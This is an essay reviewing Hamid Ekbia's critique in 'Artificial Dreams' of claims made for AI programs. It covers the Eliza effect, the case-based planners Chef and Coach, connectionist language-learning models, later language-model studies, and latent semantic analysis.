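# Hamid Ekbia on case-based reasoning, neural networks and analogy-making in "Artificial Dreams"

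## How Ekbia judges an AI program's claims about the mind

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long aimed both to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence and to learn from those machines how people do them. In *Artificial Dreams*, Hamid Ekbia (2008) reviewed fifty years of AI programs, mostly with the second aim in mind. He asked what the programs had taught cognitive science, the study of how minds work, and where people had claimed more for the programs than they actually did.

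Ekbia first trained as an engineer, taking degrees in electrical engineering in Abadan, Iran, and at the University of California, Los Angeles. He then took a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Indiana University, where he studied under Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He has been at Syracuse University since January 2023, according to the university's *Hamid Ekbia, PhD, Appointed Director of Autonomous Systems Policy Institute* (2022).

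The book has nine main chapters, each on one approach to AI and the programs that stand for it. They run from the General Problem Solver of the 1950s to Copycat, a program from Hofstadter's group that makes analogies between strings of letters. Ekbia wants to separate the "AI dreams" that researchers have realized, or could realize, from those that exist only in the way people talk. ("Dream" is no insult here. He means something that motivates inquiry and invites commitment, and he credits AI with real contributions to science.)

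Early reviewers liked *Artificial Dreams*. C. Tappert of Pace University, writing in the library magazine CHOICE, rated it "Highly Recommended" and singled out its taxonomy of the different views of AI as a major contribution. Michael Palij, in PsycCRITIQUES in March 2009, thought that cognitive psychologists who had lost touch with AI would find the coverage very interesting. The publisher selected both passages for its page on the book, and they praise the book's breadth and readability. Whether Ekbia is right about particular programs is a separate question, which depends on the standards he applies to them.

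### The three practices of AI

Ekbia says that people who work in AI do three things at once. As engineers, they build precise working systems. As scientists, they try to explain the human mind and behavior. They also describe what their machines do in psychological terms taken from the science. He calls this third activity a discursive practice, or "a way of talking", and most of his criticism concerns it.

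In AI, a program serves as both the product and the theory, which is attractive but also leads to trouble. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, saw no reason to separate the two and held that "the moment of truth is a running program." A theory of memory that runs on a computer is more concrete than older psychological theories because its author has had to spell out every step. Ekbia grants this, and notes that even Hubert Dreyfus, one of AI's harshest philosophical critics, credited the field with a certain honesty in this respect.

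Engineers and scientists judge success differently. An engineer asks whether the system performs to specification. Human behavior, Ekbia says, follows a different "logic": people seek truth and beauty, follow rules, pursue goals and will the good, and a theory of what they do has to account for all of that. So we can learn very little about people from a program that passes every engineering test, and its success doesn't close the gap between the working system and the scientific claim.

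People in AI then fill the gap with psychological terms. They say a routine "remembers" when it fetches a stored record and "learns" when it changes a number after an error. The habit is older than AI. In 1838 Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, admitted that he had been almost forced to use psychological terms because his machine's operations were so like those of the mind. He meant to keep the terms because they were "convenient and expressive". People in AI also often describe human beings in the vocabulary of machines.

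Ekbia objects that AI researchers often describe programs in words borrowed from human psychology without attending to how vague those words are. He does not object to metaphor itself, since analogies work by carrying terms from one domain to another, and he thinks they may well be the core of human thought. But once everyone says that a program remembers, the question of whether its storage and retrieval resemble human remembering looks settled, although nobody has investigated it. This uncritical attitude then affects the technical work. Researchers base the next system on the last description and add more imagery and terminology, so language that should have connected the code to the psychological claim makes it harder to check one against the other.

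Matters are made worse because computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers all use words like "symbol" and "representation" but mean different things by them. Ekbia blames this for a good deal of talking past each other, and for research centers reinventing each other's work. Still, the claim that the gap widens is a historical one, so it needs cases to support it.

### The Generalized Eliza Effect and the attribution fallacy

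In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that could play a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing what users typed as questions. Some users still believed it understood them, and people in AI came to call this the Eliza effect. Hofstadter illustrates its simplest form with a cash machine that displays THANK YOU at the end of a transaction. A naive customer might think the machine is grateful, when it has only displayed a stored string.

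Ekbia thinks the same thing happens far beyond typed conversation, with programs whose authors present them as dealing with a visit to the zoo or a football game, and with computer-made paintings and mazurkas in the style of Chopin. Hence the name Generalized Eliza Effect. He defines it by the "often-exaggerated abilities" of AI programs and machines to delude someone who looks at them only casually. (The phrasing is clumsy, since taken literally it is the power to delude that somebody has exaggerated. The surrounding pages make the sense clear enough: programs have a power to seem more capable than they are.)

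The attribution fallacy, which Ekbia calls the flip side of the effect, is people's propensity to accept uncritically the implicit suggestion that a program "is dealing with real-world situations." The effect concerns how the program and its makers' description of it can influence an observer, while the fallacy concerns how ready the observer is to accept the suggestion.

Ekbia's example is a program that supposedly explains why a space shuttle launch failed. People who hear of it assume that it has an image or model of the launch roughly comparable to their own, but Ekbia warns that the truth may be extremely remote from that. He does not describe the inside of such a program, but it might contain a token named LAUNCH, another named FAILED, and a stored rule that links them through a third named SEAL. When a user asks for an explanation, the program follows the link and prints a sentence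 about a faulty seal. It would run just as well if the programmer had named the tokens X1, X2 and X3, but those names would not make anyone think of rockets.

In this imaginary case, the Generalized Eliza Effect is the pull that those names and the printed sentence have on a reader. The reader commits the attribution fallacy by concluding from the sentence that the program knows what a launch is. Each can be addressed separately. Renaming the tokens would remove most of the effect, and a reader can avoid the fallacy without any change to the code by asking what SEAL is connected to inside the program.

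Ekbia observes that articles about AI programs switch between the real event and the model's tiny, stripped-down version of it, until even a critical reader has no clear idea how small the program's world is. Few authors, he remarks, warn readers that "entities in models appear to be much more complex than they really are." He mainly blames the researchers, though with some sympathy, because they have a lot invested in their projects, are under pressure to satisfy scientists and engineers at once, and, being human, are partly taken in by the effect themselves.

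These two ideas explain why the impression that a program understands something is poor evidence that it does, but they don't show that the impression is false. A program with a rich and accurate model of a shuttle launch would also impress a casual observer. To distinguish it from the program with three tokens, somebody has to look inside them or devise a test that only one could pass.

### Matching words and deeds

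Looking inside a program is half of Ekbia's method, which he adapts from the "critical technical practice" of Philip Agre, an AI researcher who had tried to reform the field from within. Ekbia calls his version a technical-critical practice, meaning that a critic should deal with the formal and technical detail of a system as well as the assumptions behind it. He borrows a good deal from sociologists of science but finds that they sometimes stand too far from the technical questions. Ekbia (2008), who aims "to contribute, rather than refute," writes in *Epilogue*, the book's closing chapter, that scientists have the opposite failing. They review and replicate each other's work but seldom examine the background assumptions that guide it, and leave that to philosophers and other outsiders.

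This makes Ekbia tolerant of ordinary bugs, which all technical work has. He looks at whether the researchers go back to the assumption that caused a problem or keep the assumption and patch the symptom. He also asks whether they began with a small domain that they understood well, as scientists normally do, or went straight from a raw intuition to a complicated system. Finally, he checks whether they kept to their stated principles, such as psychological realism, from one version to the next.

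Ekbia therefore judges a project's importance less by its size, scope or sophistication than by whether what the system does and signifies agrees with what its makers say it does and signifies. He does not define "signifies" here, but the natural reading is what we could learn about thought, if anything, from the system's working. On that reading, a project can fail because its makers overstate the system's performance, or because they report the performance accurately but overstate what follows from it for psychology. The second failure is harder to catch, since every number in the report can be correct.

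Ekbia argues that a program that seems trivial in its ambitions may be more promising than a huge project with "hidden disparities between word and deed." This goes against the usual practice of ranking programs by how much they can do.

The criterion that claims should match performance also goes too far if one takes it as the whole standard. A pocket calculator with an accurate manual meets it perfectly but teaches us nothing about how people do sums in their heads. A project that meets the criterion is honest, but its results may be very small, and to contribute to cognitive science it must also tell us something about cognition. Ekbia's wording leaves room for this (he says "may be more promising"), but anyone who applies the criterion to a particular program should ask separately whether the claims match the performance and whether the project tells us anything about cognition.

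### "Nothing but X", "nothing to do with Y"

Ekbia finds this kind of overstatement in how whole schools of AI present themselves, as well as in claims about single programs. Every so often, advocates of a new approach promise to overthrow the earlier ones. In their manifestos, they tend to claim that intelligence is nothing but X, that it has nothing to do with Y, or both, where X is what the new school offers and Y is usually what the previous school valued.

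Ekbia's table gives eight examples of the claim that intelligence is nothing but X and has nothing to do with Y. In case-based reasoning, a program solves a new problem by retrieving a stored episode, adapting it and storing the result. Here X is reminiscence and Y is logic. Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units whose connection strengths change through training. Its X is neuron-like computation and its Y is symbols and rules. Both are reactions against an older doctrine, also in the table, that intelligence is the manipulation of symbolic tokens.

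Ekbia thinks none of these dichotomies holds up in the real world. The revolution becomes a reform, and mainstream AI absorbs it, with the old assumptions still present under new labels. He compares the new schools to the anarchists of a century ago, whose assassinations shook Europe without changing the social order, and most of whom ended up in one of the traditional political camps.

Critics can use this pattern to test programs, though Ekbia does not put it in quite this way. A slogan of the second form implies that a program should work without something specific. If intelligence has nothing to do with logic, a case-based program should work without logical rules, and if it has nothing to do with symbols, a neural network should not depend on symbols that its designers built into the input. A critic can check this by examining the program.

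The slogans in the table are Ekbia's own summaries, and how fair they are to a school depends on what its members wrote. The eight rows correspond to the book's first eight chapters, so the table has no row for the ninth approach, the analogy-making programs of Hofstadter's group. Ekbia offers the rows only as salient examples, but he also cites Hofstadter for the suggestion that analogy may be the core of cognition, which is fairly close to a "nothing but" claim.

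Ekbia has continued to expect schools of AI to replace one another. In a December 2024 television interview, quoted in Maxwell School's *Ekbia Discusses the Transformative Future of AI on FINTECH.TV* (2024), he predicted that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, would dominate "for a while, but not necessarily in the long run." The prediction fits his view of the field's history but hardly tests it, because it has no date attached.

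### The complaint about old and minor systems

People who work in AI can object that every field has some weak work, and a critic who looks for it will find it. Ekbia admits that he sometimes chose systems that are "old, minor, or insignificant", in some cases even in the view of the people who made them.

He answers that such systems reveal the full strength of the Eliza effect. Because they are inferior examples of AI, they show how susceptible we are to it in a way that better examples cannot. The reasoning seems to be that a strong program's abilities explain some of why it impresses us, though it is hard to say how much, while a weak program impresses us almost entirely because of what we read into it. Ekbia counts this among AI's main "indirect" lessons for cognitive science, since it is a finding about people.

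The answer is a good defense of that lesson but a much weaker defense of any verdict on AI itself. Somebody who picks cases because they show an illusion vividly can't learn from them how common the illusion is, and one can't tell from a poor program whether a better one built on the same principles would do what its makers hoped. The complaint is especially strong for the chapter on case-based reasoning, because its two main programs, Coach (American football) and Chef (cooking), date from the 1980s, about twenty years before the book came out.

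## Case-based reasoning: the programs Coach and Chef

Coach and Chef were developed at Yale University in the 1980s, where Roger Schank and his students were writing programs that solved new problems by adapting old solutions. This approach, case-based reasoning, worked well as engineering, and by 2008 it had spread to law, manufacturing, education and much commercial software. But Schank's group also meant it as a theory of how people think, and Ekbia focuses on that theory.

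### Memory and logic

In *Coach and Chef*, the fifth chapter of *Artificial Dreams*, Ekbia (2008) finds two claims in the name "case-based reasoning". The positive claim, in "case-based", is that people reason and learn from experience, and that what they retain of it is central to how they understand the world. The 
negative claim, in "reasoning", is a challenge to formal logic as the model of thought. Schank and Leake (1989) make both claims when they write that people facing new situations "seldom reason from first principles" and start from memories of similar ones.

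One of the two claims could be true even if the other is false. A doctor might think of a diagnosis because she remembers an earlier patient, and then use strict deduction to rule it out.

Schank's work on memory grew out of his work on language. He first devised conceptual dependency, a notation that represents a sentence's meaning in the same way whatever language the sentence is in. With the psychologist Robert Abelson he then added scripts, which give the usual order of events in a familiar scene such as a restaurant meal, so that a program can predict the next event and detect when it doesn't happen. In *Dynamic Memory* (1982), he replaced scripts with more general packets of memory, which are revised when an expectation fails. Storing whole episodes required only a small further change. Psychologists adopted scripts as a model of cognition, and *Notes on Case-Based Reasoning*, a set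 of university course notes, treats scripts as unique in this respect.

Ekbia subtitles his chapter "Wittgenstein's Scruffy Dream". "Scruffy" was the nickname for researchers like Schank, who built programs from informal everyday knowledge and left logic to the "neats". Ludwig Wittgenstein first treated language as a logical picture of facts and later looked for meaning in how people use words, which is presumably why his name goes with the scruffies. His remark in the chapter's epigraph, that we talk of artificial feet but not of "artificial pain in the foot", is less favorable to them. An artificial foot is good enough if one can walk on it, but pain doesn't seem replaceable by a part that does the same job. One can ask whether remembering, which case-based programs are meant to reproduce, is more like the foot or the pain.

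### Chef and the soggy broccoli

Kristian Hammond wrote Chef for his doctorate under Schank. A user asks for a dish with certain ingredients and tastes, and the program must produce a single recipe that includes them all. *Case-based Planning* (Hammond 1986) prints a complete run of the program for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli.

The program first checks the request against its warnings from past failures and finds none that apply. It then looks for a stored recipe that meets as many of the goals as possible. According to the digest of Hammond's 1989 book at CogSci Summaries, it breaks ties by comparing how much further work each recipe would need. It retrieves beef with green beans, which matches two of the three goals exactly and the third in part, since green beans and broccoli are both vegetables.

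Next, Chef replaces the beans with broccoli. A small rule attached to broccoli adds a step for chopping it. In the new recipe, the cook stir-fries the marinated beef for one minute, adds the broccoli and stir-fries for three more minutes.

Because Chef can't cook the dish, it tests the recipe in a simulator, a set of inference rules that give the effect of each step on each ingredient. The program then checks the result against the dish's requirements, which include tender beef and crisp broccoli, and finds that the broccoli is soggy.

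To explain the failure, Chef works back through the same rules with a fixed list of questions. The beef has released 4.8 teaspoons of thin liquid and the broccoli has cooked in it. The liquid serves no goal of the recipe, but the step that produced it does, because frying makes the beef tender. Chef therefore can't just drop the step.

This explanation fits one of about twenty abstract types of planning failure in the program's memory. In this type, a side effect of one process spoils a condition that another process needs at the same time. The entry lists three repairs: split the step, do the troublesome part another way, or add something that removes the side effect. Chef can work out the details of only the first. In the repaired recipe, the cook fries the broccoli for three minutes, takes it out, fries the beef for three minutes, and returns the broccoli for another half minute.

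Finally, Chef files the recipe under the goals it meets and the failure it avoids. It also adds a more general warning for next time. The rule about liquid holds for any meat, so the warning covers meat with any crisp vegetable. The recipe itself stays specific. Hammond argues that a generalized recipe would be no easier to adapt and would lose details that are useful when somebody wants the same dish again.

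When a user asks for chicken with snow peas, the warning makes Chef add avoiding soggy vegetables to its goals before it searches. It passes over a recipe for chicken with green beans, which is superficially closer to the request, and adapts beef with broccoli, so the cook fries the snow peas separately. The result is attractive because beef with broccoli resembles the requested dish in a way that matters to a cook and that a count of shared ingredients would miss.

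### What Chef's kitchen leaves out

Chef groups foods into classes such as meat and vegetable and distinguishes them by features such as taste, texture, size and color. Its recipes list ingredients with amounts and steps with times. The recipe for beef and broccoli includes no oil and no heat setting. The one for chicken has the cook chop the snow peas into "chunks" and fry them for three minutes, which suits broccoli but would leave most snow peas limp. Readers who cook will supply the oil and the heat without noticing, and may then credit the program with knowing about them. Ekbia lists "a cooking session" among his examples of the Generalized Eliza Effect.

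Hammond could have added the missing oil quickly, but the simulator is a bigger problem. Hammond points out that Chef can always explain its failures, because the same rules produce and explain them. No cook can always do this. The program already contained the facts that meat sweats when stir-fried and that too much liquid makes vegetables soggy before it "discovered" that they could combine badly. It gained a link that brings them up earlier.

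Hammond acknowledges much of this. He calls the simulation the program's equivalent of the real world, and he says learning lies in "the storing and indexing" of plans. But he also describes a case-based planner as testing its model of the world against the real one. Chef can't do that, so if its rule about meat were false, running the program would not reveal the error.

Ekbia's criteria give a mixed verdict on Chef, though this application of them is not his. Hammond's claims about Chef as a planner match its performance fairly well, since it reuses its plans and avoids repeating failures, as he says it does. His claim about people is less well supported. He opens with a surgeon, an architect and a driver going home, who he says all recall an old plan and modify it. The examples are plausible, but he compares Chef only with other programs, not with surgeons or cooks. In the abstract of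 *Case-Based Reasoning*, Slade (1991) still presented the approach both as "a scientific cognitive model" and as a cure for the shortcomings of rule-based expert systems, but Chef is evidence mainly for the second claim.

Chef is also poor evidence that thought has nothing to do with logic. In his abstract, Hammond describes a case-based planner as relying on memory "instead of a base of rules", but Chef needs rules to modify recipes, simulate them and explain what went wrong. Chaining from rules to consequences is about as close to deduction as a program gets. Chef does support the weaker claim that one needn't deduce every plan from scratch, but few logicians would have denied that.

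Ekbia also reproduces diagrams from Whisper, a program further removed from deduction, which Brian Funt described in 1980. Whisper predicted how a pile of blocks would collapse. It kept a picture of the pile on a grid, moved a block in the picture, and inspected the result through a simulated retina to see whether anything had collided. A purely logical system would have to prove a collision from the coordinates. But Whisper did not work from remembered cases, so it supports only the negative claim, not the positive one.

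### Football inside Coach

Gregg Collins, also at Yale, developed Coach around his 1987 thesis, *Plan Creation: Using Strategies as Blueprints*. Like Chef, Coach repairs plans that fail, but its plans are American football plays, which an opponent is trying to defeat. Explaining a failure therefore serves a different purpose than it does in Chef.

Someone who knows why the broccoli went soggy more or less knows what to do about it, but knowing why a football play failed may not be enough to fix it. Suppose the quarterback, who starts the play with the ball, keeps it and runs around the end of the line, where the cornerback, a defender stationed out wide, tackles him. Coach can identify the cause, but no teammate is close enough to block the cornerback, and on another route some other defender would make the tackle. In a second play, the sweep, the halfback carries the ball around the end,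 and the cornerback tackles him too.

Coach solves this problem with a strategy called the fork, after the chess move in which one piece attacks two others. The attacker combines two threats that the same defender has to stop, waits for him to commit to stopping one, and carries out the other. Coach applies this strategy to the two failed runs and produces the option play, in which the quarterback runs wide with the halfback alongside. If the cornerback goes for the quarterback, the quarterback tosses the ball to the halfback, and if the cornerback covers the halfback, the quarterback keeps it. Ekbia's chapter includes a diagram of this play and Collins's table for the fork.

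The derivation depends only on the players' roles and positions, who has the ball, and which defender can reach whom in time. On a real football field, the option is risky largely because a hurried toss can end up on the ground, and quarterbacks spend years learning to read the defender, but the program's reasoning includes neither fact. Football coaches had used option plays for decades, so the play was new only relative to the program's own stock of plays.

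"Using strategies as blueprints" is a fair description of what Coach does, and a more accurate one than the program's name. But a blueprint isn't a memory of an episode. The fork is an abstract scheme that Coach fills in with particular players, and it looks more like a rule than like the reminiscence that Ekbia attributes to case-based AI in his table. So Coach does little to test the positive claim, however well it performs.

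Collins did look at how people explain failures. In *Teleology + Bugs = Explanations* (1985), he analyzed his own encounter with a Coke machine that returned every quarter but sold him a 55-cent Coke for 30 cents in nickels and dimes. He concluded that a quarter had stuck in the sensor, where it blocked other quarters and counted toward each sale. Almost everyone he told about it agreed with the explanation. But this is only one episode, and their agreement doesn't show that they reached the answer by the same steps.

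Psychologists have since found better evidence for abstract strategies than Coach provided. *Abstract strategy learning underlies flexible transfer in physical problem solving* reports three experiments in which people who worked through related puzzles learned strategies such as "catapult" or "support" rather than a better general model of the physical world. They reused a strategy only when its preconditions held, and could adjust it to objects with new weights. Coach does something similar with the fork, although the puzzles had no opponent.

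### The reply from memory and indexing

Researchers in the field can answer that every model simplifies, and that nobody should judge a theory of memory by how much its programs encode about oil or fumbles. In *Retrieving Events from Case Memory*, Janet Kolodner, one of Schank's former students, calls a memory for cases perhaps the most important support that a case-based reasoner needs. On this view, Chef is really about how a planner finds the right episode, and cooking is only the test domain.

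Ekbia ought to accept the first half of that reply, since he prefers projects that start from small, well-understood domains. Chef's small domain is not a fault as long as readers know how small it is. Ekbia also knew the field from the inside. His preface credits David Leake, who wrote with Schank on case-based explanation, with starting him on the path to becoming a "real" AI person.

The second half is less convincing, because the simplification removes much of the problem the theory is about. Kolodner describes a host who remembers that a guest, Anne, refused fish at the host's house but ate mahi-mahi in a restaurant. The host works out that her own fish came whole, with the head on, while the restaurant's was a fillet and more like steak, so she decides to try swordfish. She had to notice that the head mattered. A program like Chef can make that connection only if its programmer has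 already supplied a feature for it. Chef can choose sensibly among its features after a single failure, which is a real achievement, but Hammond wrote the list of features, along with the twenty types of failure.

Ekbia asks technical researchers to go back to their assumptions instead of patching symptoms, and a later project of Collins's does this rather well. In *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System*, Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues gave up the assumption that a plan is a complete program and that a failure must lie inside it. In their chess system, the fault could lie in the player. The system lost a rook to a discovered attack, where one piece moves and opens a line for another, and traced the loss to looking for threats only from the piece that had just moved. It then changed where it looked. The researchers still had to supply the system's model of itself.

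Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, bases case-based reasoning on two tenets that concern the world more than the mind, that similar problems have similar solutions and that the same types of problem tend to recur. Where both hold, reusing old solutions is a good strategy for anyone, including a machine quite unlike us. That makes it more likely that people do it too, but it doesn't show how they do it. The wider psychological claim has remained mostly speculative. Öztürk and Tidemann (2013), in *A review of case-based reasoning in cognition–action continuum*, still offer as a conjecture that the main mechanism of case-based reasoning applies to cognitive tasks at various levels.

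Case memory has since returned in agents that run on language models. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, gave such an agent a bank of its past successes and failures and trained it to select useful ones for new tasks, without changing the language model. The case memory added between 4.7 and 9.6 percentage points on tasks unlike those the agent had trained on. Two of the complaints against Chef no longer apply, because such an agent doesn't need Hammond's hand-written list of features and its language model was trained on text about frying oil. This work revives case-based reasoning as engineering, but not yet as a claim about cognition. Reviving that claim would require giving people and the agent the same past cases and the same new problem, then checking whether they recall the same cases and make the same mistakes.

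## Neural networks that learn language, before and after deep learning

Hammond had to write out the features and rules that Chef used to compare recipes. Connectionists hoped to skip most of that work by building a network of simple units and adjusting it with examples until it behaved correctly. In *Language Learning*, the sixth chapter of *Artificial Dreams*, Ekbia (2008) traces the idea back to David Hume, who thought that mental activity was mainly association between ideas, and to the theories of neural circuits that Donald Hebb and others published in the 1940s and 1950s. Interest in the idea revived in 1986, when a group around David Rumelhart and James McClelland published *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Ekbia examines the approach through language, and says no other topic in AI has been as "challenging, elusive, and thwarting".

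Each unit in a network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each one by the weight of the connection it came through, and adds up the results. In the simplest networks, the unit switches on if the sum exceeds its threshold. Suppose two active inputs reach a unit through weights of 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The sum is 0.3, so the unit stays off. If it should have been on, the training procedure slightly raises both weights and lowers the threshold. If a unit comes on when it should have stayed off, the procedure does the reverse. After thousands of corrections, the network usually gives the right output for most of its examples, and often for new inputs that resemble them. Networks with intermediate layers need a further step, backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it to reduce the error. Developers train today's language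 models in much the same way, with billions of weights and the next word of a text as the right answer.

Neural networks only loosely resemble the brain. In *An Introduction to Connectionism*, an online appendix to the book, Ekbia (2012) describes the unit as "an abstract neuron". It lacks the roughly 10,000 synapses of a real neuron, as well as the chemistry, the spatial layout and the time that signals take to travel.

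### The past tense and the training schedule

Young children often say *went* at first, then start saying *goed* or *wented*, and later return to *went*. Plotted over time, their accuracy with irregular verbs forms a U. Psychologists usually explained this by saying that the child memorizes some forms, discovers the rule of adding *-ed*, applies it too widely, and finally learns the exceptions.

In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, reproduced the U-shaped pattern with a network that contained no such rule. It had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Every input was connected to every output, giving 211,600 weights. They first trained the network for ten passes on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, about four-fifths of them regular,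 and ran another 190 passes. When the new verbs were added, the network began to put regular endings on irregular verbs it had previously got right, then gradually recovered. It also produced most of the right sound features for 86 rarer verbs it had not been trained on. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules."

Two years later Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, called the model a "tour de force" but criticized it thoroughly. They argued that the U-shaped curve came from the training schedule. The network's vocabulary had jumped from 10 verbs to 420, and from mostly irregular to mostly regular, just as the errors began. Transcripts of children's speech show no such jump in the share of regular verbs when children start saying *goed*. If so, Rumelhart and McClelland had reproduced the children's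 errors through a cause that is absent in children, and their figures, even if all correct, might not explain why the dip happens.

Pinker and Prince also examined how the network represented words. A word's sounds come in order, but a set of units that are on or off has no order, so Rumelhart and McClelland split each word into overlapping triples. *Strip* becomes *str*, *tri* and *rip*, plus a triple at each end that includes the word boundary. They then replaced the sounds in each triple with phonetic features. This code distinguishes all the verbs in their sample, but it fails elsewhere. In the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight", but both words have the same set of triples. *Silt* and *slit* have no triples in common, though they sound alike to us.

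This matters for the slogan that Ekbia attributes to connectionism, that intelligence has nothing to do with symbols and rules. The network had no rule for the past tense, but its designers had supplied a theory of speech sounds. They also deliberately switched on some incorrect features in the code so that the network would generalize better. Pinker and Prince use the name "eliminative connectionism" for the view that networks will replace rules altogether. They think the model largely exemplifies something milder, a system with its own unusual set of symbols. The model also failed on about a third of the new regular verbs and made mistakes that no child makes, such as producing *membled* for *mailed*.

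Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman answered the objection about the schedule in 1991. They trained a network with an intermediate layer on invented verbs and kept the vocabulary the same size throughout. Individual verbs still went from right to wrong and back again, because adding a suffix and changing a vowel compete for the same weights. The errors depended on how many verbs of each type there were and how often each one occurred. So a network can produce the dip without a sudden jump, and Pinker and Prince's objection applies to the 1986 simulation rather than to connectionism in general. But Plunkett and Marchman chose the mixture of verbs, and a network that can give many different curves, depending on the mixture, gets less credit for giving the right one. (Ekbia cites a paper on this problem, by Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler, titled "How persuasive is a good fit?")

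The debate went on for decades. McClelland and Patterson pointed out that children acquire regular inflection gradually and that a verb's sound and meaning both affect it. They said networks predict both findings and symbolic rules don't. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had "won", but found that the model's core ideas had spread widely and turned attention toward the statistics of language.

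### Rules or remembered words

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) took up the same question with a modern language model in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*. They needed a part of English where rules and analogy predict different things, and chose nouns formed from adjectives. Adjectives in *-able* quite reliably take *-ity*, as in *availability*, and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, as in *selfishness*, but adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either ending.

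They invented 200 adjectives, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, and checked that none occurred in the training text of GPT-J, an open model. For each adjective, they measured whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the noun in *-ity* or *-ness*. They also fitted two older kinds of cognitive model to the same text. Rule models infer rules for choosing the suffix, while analogy models store known words and choose the suffix whose words are most similar overall to the new one. For adjectives with regular endings, both kinds matched GPT-J equally well. For adjectives in *-ous*, the best analogy model agreed with GPT-J 70.3% of the time and the best rule model 65.7%. For those in *-ive*, the gap was smaller, 68.8% against 66.2%, and not statistically significant.

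A second test gives better evidence. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that were frequent in its training text, even with endings like *-ish* that almost always take *-ness*. A rule that adds *-ness* to any adjective in *-ish* would work the same way however often people had written *selfishness*. Hofmann and colleagues say their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J uses rules here. That is a little strong, since a network could combine a rule-like mechanism with memories of common words, and they studied its outputs rather than its weights. But the findings do show that stored words affect even its most regular behavior.

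They then asked 22 native speakers to choose between the nouns. An analogy model that counts each distinct word once, however common it is, matched the speakers' majority choice for 76% of the *-ive* adjectives and 64% of the *-ous* ones. GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%. GPT-4, a much larger model, matched it for 44% and 40%, both below the 50% expected by chance.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between people and the models to word frequency. Most known adjectives that resemble the invented *pepulative* favor *-ity*. Among those ending in *-lative*, 88 have nouns in *-ity* and 27 have nouns in *-ness*. But *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text and *manipulativity* only 26 times, and GPT-J prefers *-ness* for *pepulative*. People seem to count each distinct word once, while these models are influenced by every occurrence. Newer models may do better than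 GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but GPT-4 was less humanlike than the smaller GPT-J on the variable endings.

So Rumelhart and McClelland were right that a network can behave regularly without a rule for each regularity. But this experiment does not support their other claim, that children learn the same way.

### Starting small

A network can take in a verb all at once, but it receives a sentence one word at a time. Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network copies the state of its middle layer after each word and feeds the copy back in with the next word, which gives it a memory of earlier words. Elman trained it to predict the next word. In "boys who like the dog run", it has to predict the plural verb "run" after the singular noun "dog", because the verb's subject is "boys".

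Elman (1993) found that the network failed when he gave it the full range of complex sentences from the start. It succeeded if he began with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. It also succeeded with the full range of sentences if he limited its memory at first, by wiping the copied state every few words, and then gradually relaxed the limit. A network with a short memory can pick up only short patterns, such as which words are nouns and which verbs go with plurals, and it can build on these later. Elman suggested that children's limited memory might help them in the same way, as a precondition for learning language rather than a handicap. (He also reported that networks sometimes have to "start big" instead, and tried to explain both results by the same principles of learning.)

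In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) got the opposite result. Their networks learned complex sentences from the start, and often did worse when the complex ones came late. The advantage of starting with the full mix of sentences grew when they made the sentences more realistic by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. They suspected that Elman's network had failed because its initial weights were extremely small. If so, a finding about how children mature depended on a setting with no obvious counterpart in a child.

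Ekbia took part in this dispute himself. In a 2003 paper, he, Joshua Goldberg and David Landy called it "An Unresolved Dilemma for Connectionist Models of Language Learning". In *When Less is Less and When Less is More*, Conway, Ellefson and Christiansen (2003) were still examining when it helps to present the input in stages.

Language models have since allowed a much larger test. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the early teens. Many teams in the first round ordered their text from easy to hard, and the organizers reported that this rarely brought consistent gains. This result favors Rohde and Plaut over Elman on staged input. It is weaker evidence about staged memory, because a model that starts with simple texts can still have its whole context available from the beginning of training.

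### Meaning from word counts

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is an attempt to explain how people know what thousands of words mean, which neither the past-tense network nor Elman's was meant to do. It starts by counting which words occur in which passages. It uses linear algebra instead of step-by-step training, but like a connectionist network it represents a word as a pattern of numbers. The table gives the counts for four words in four short passages, with an arrow where the analysis changes a count. *Car* occurs only in passage A and *automobile* only in passage B, while *engine* occurs in both. *Petal* occurs in C and D.

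| Word | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| automobile | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| engine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| petal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the raw counts, *car* and *automobile* have nothing in common because they never appear in the same passage. LSA applies singular value decomposition, which splits the table into independent patterns and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. The strongest pattern here is "A and B together", the next is "C and D together", and the weakest is the difference between A and B. Rebuilding the table from only the first two patterns gives *car* and *automobile* identical rows, because *engine* appears with both.

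In 1997, Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais applied this to an encyclopedia, with about 300 patterns. Their program scored 64.4% on a multiple-choice synonym test from an English exam for foreign students. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. Landauer and Dumais titled their paper "A solution to Plato's problem", after the question of how people come to know so much from so little experience.

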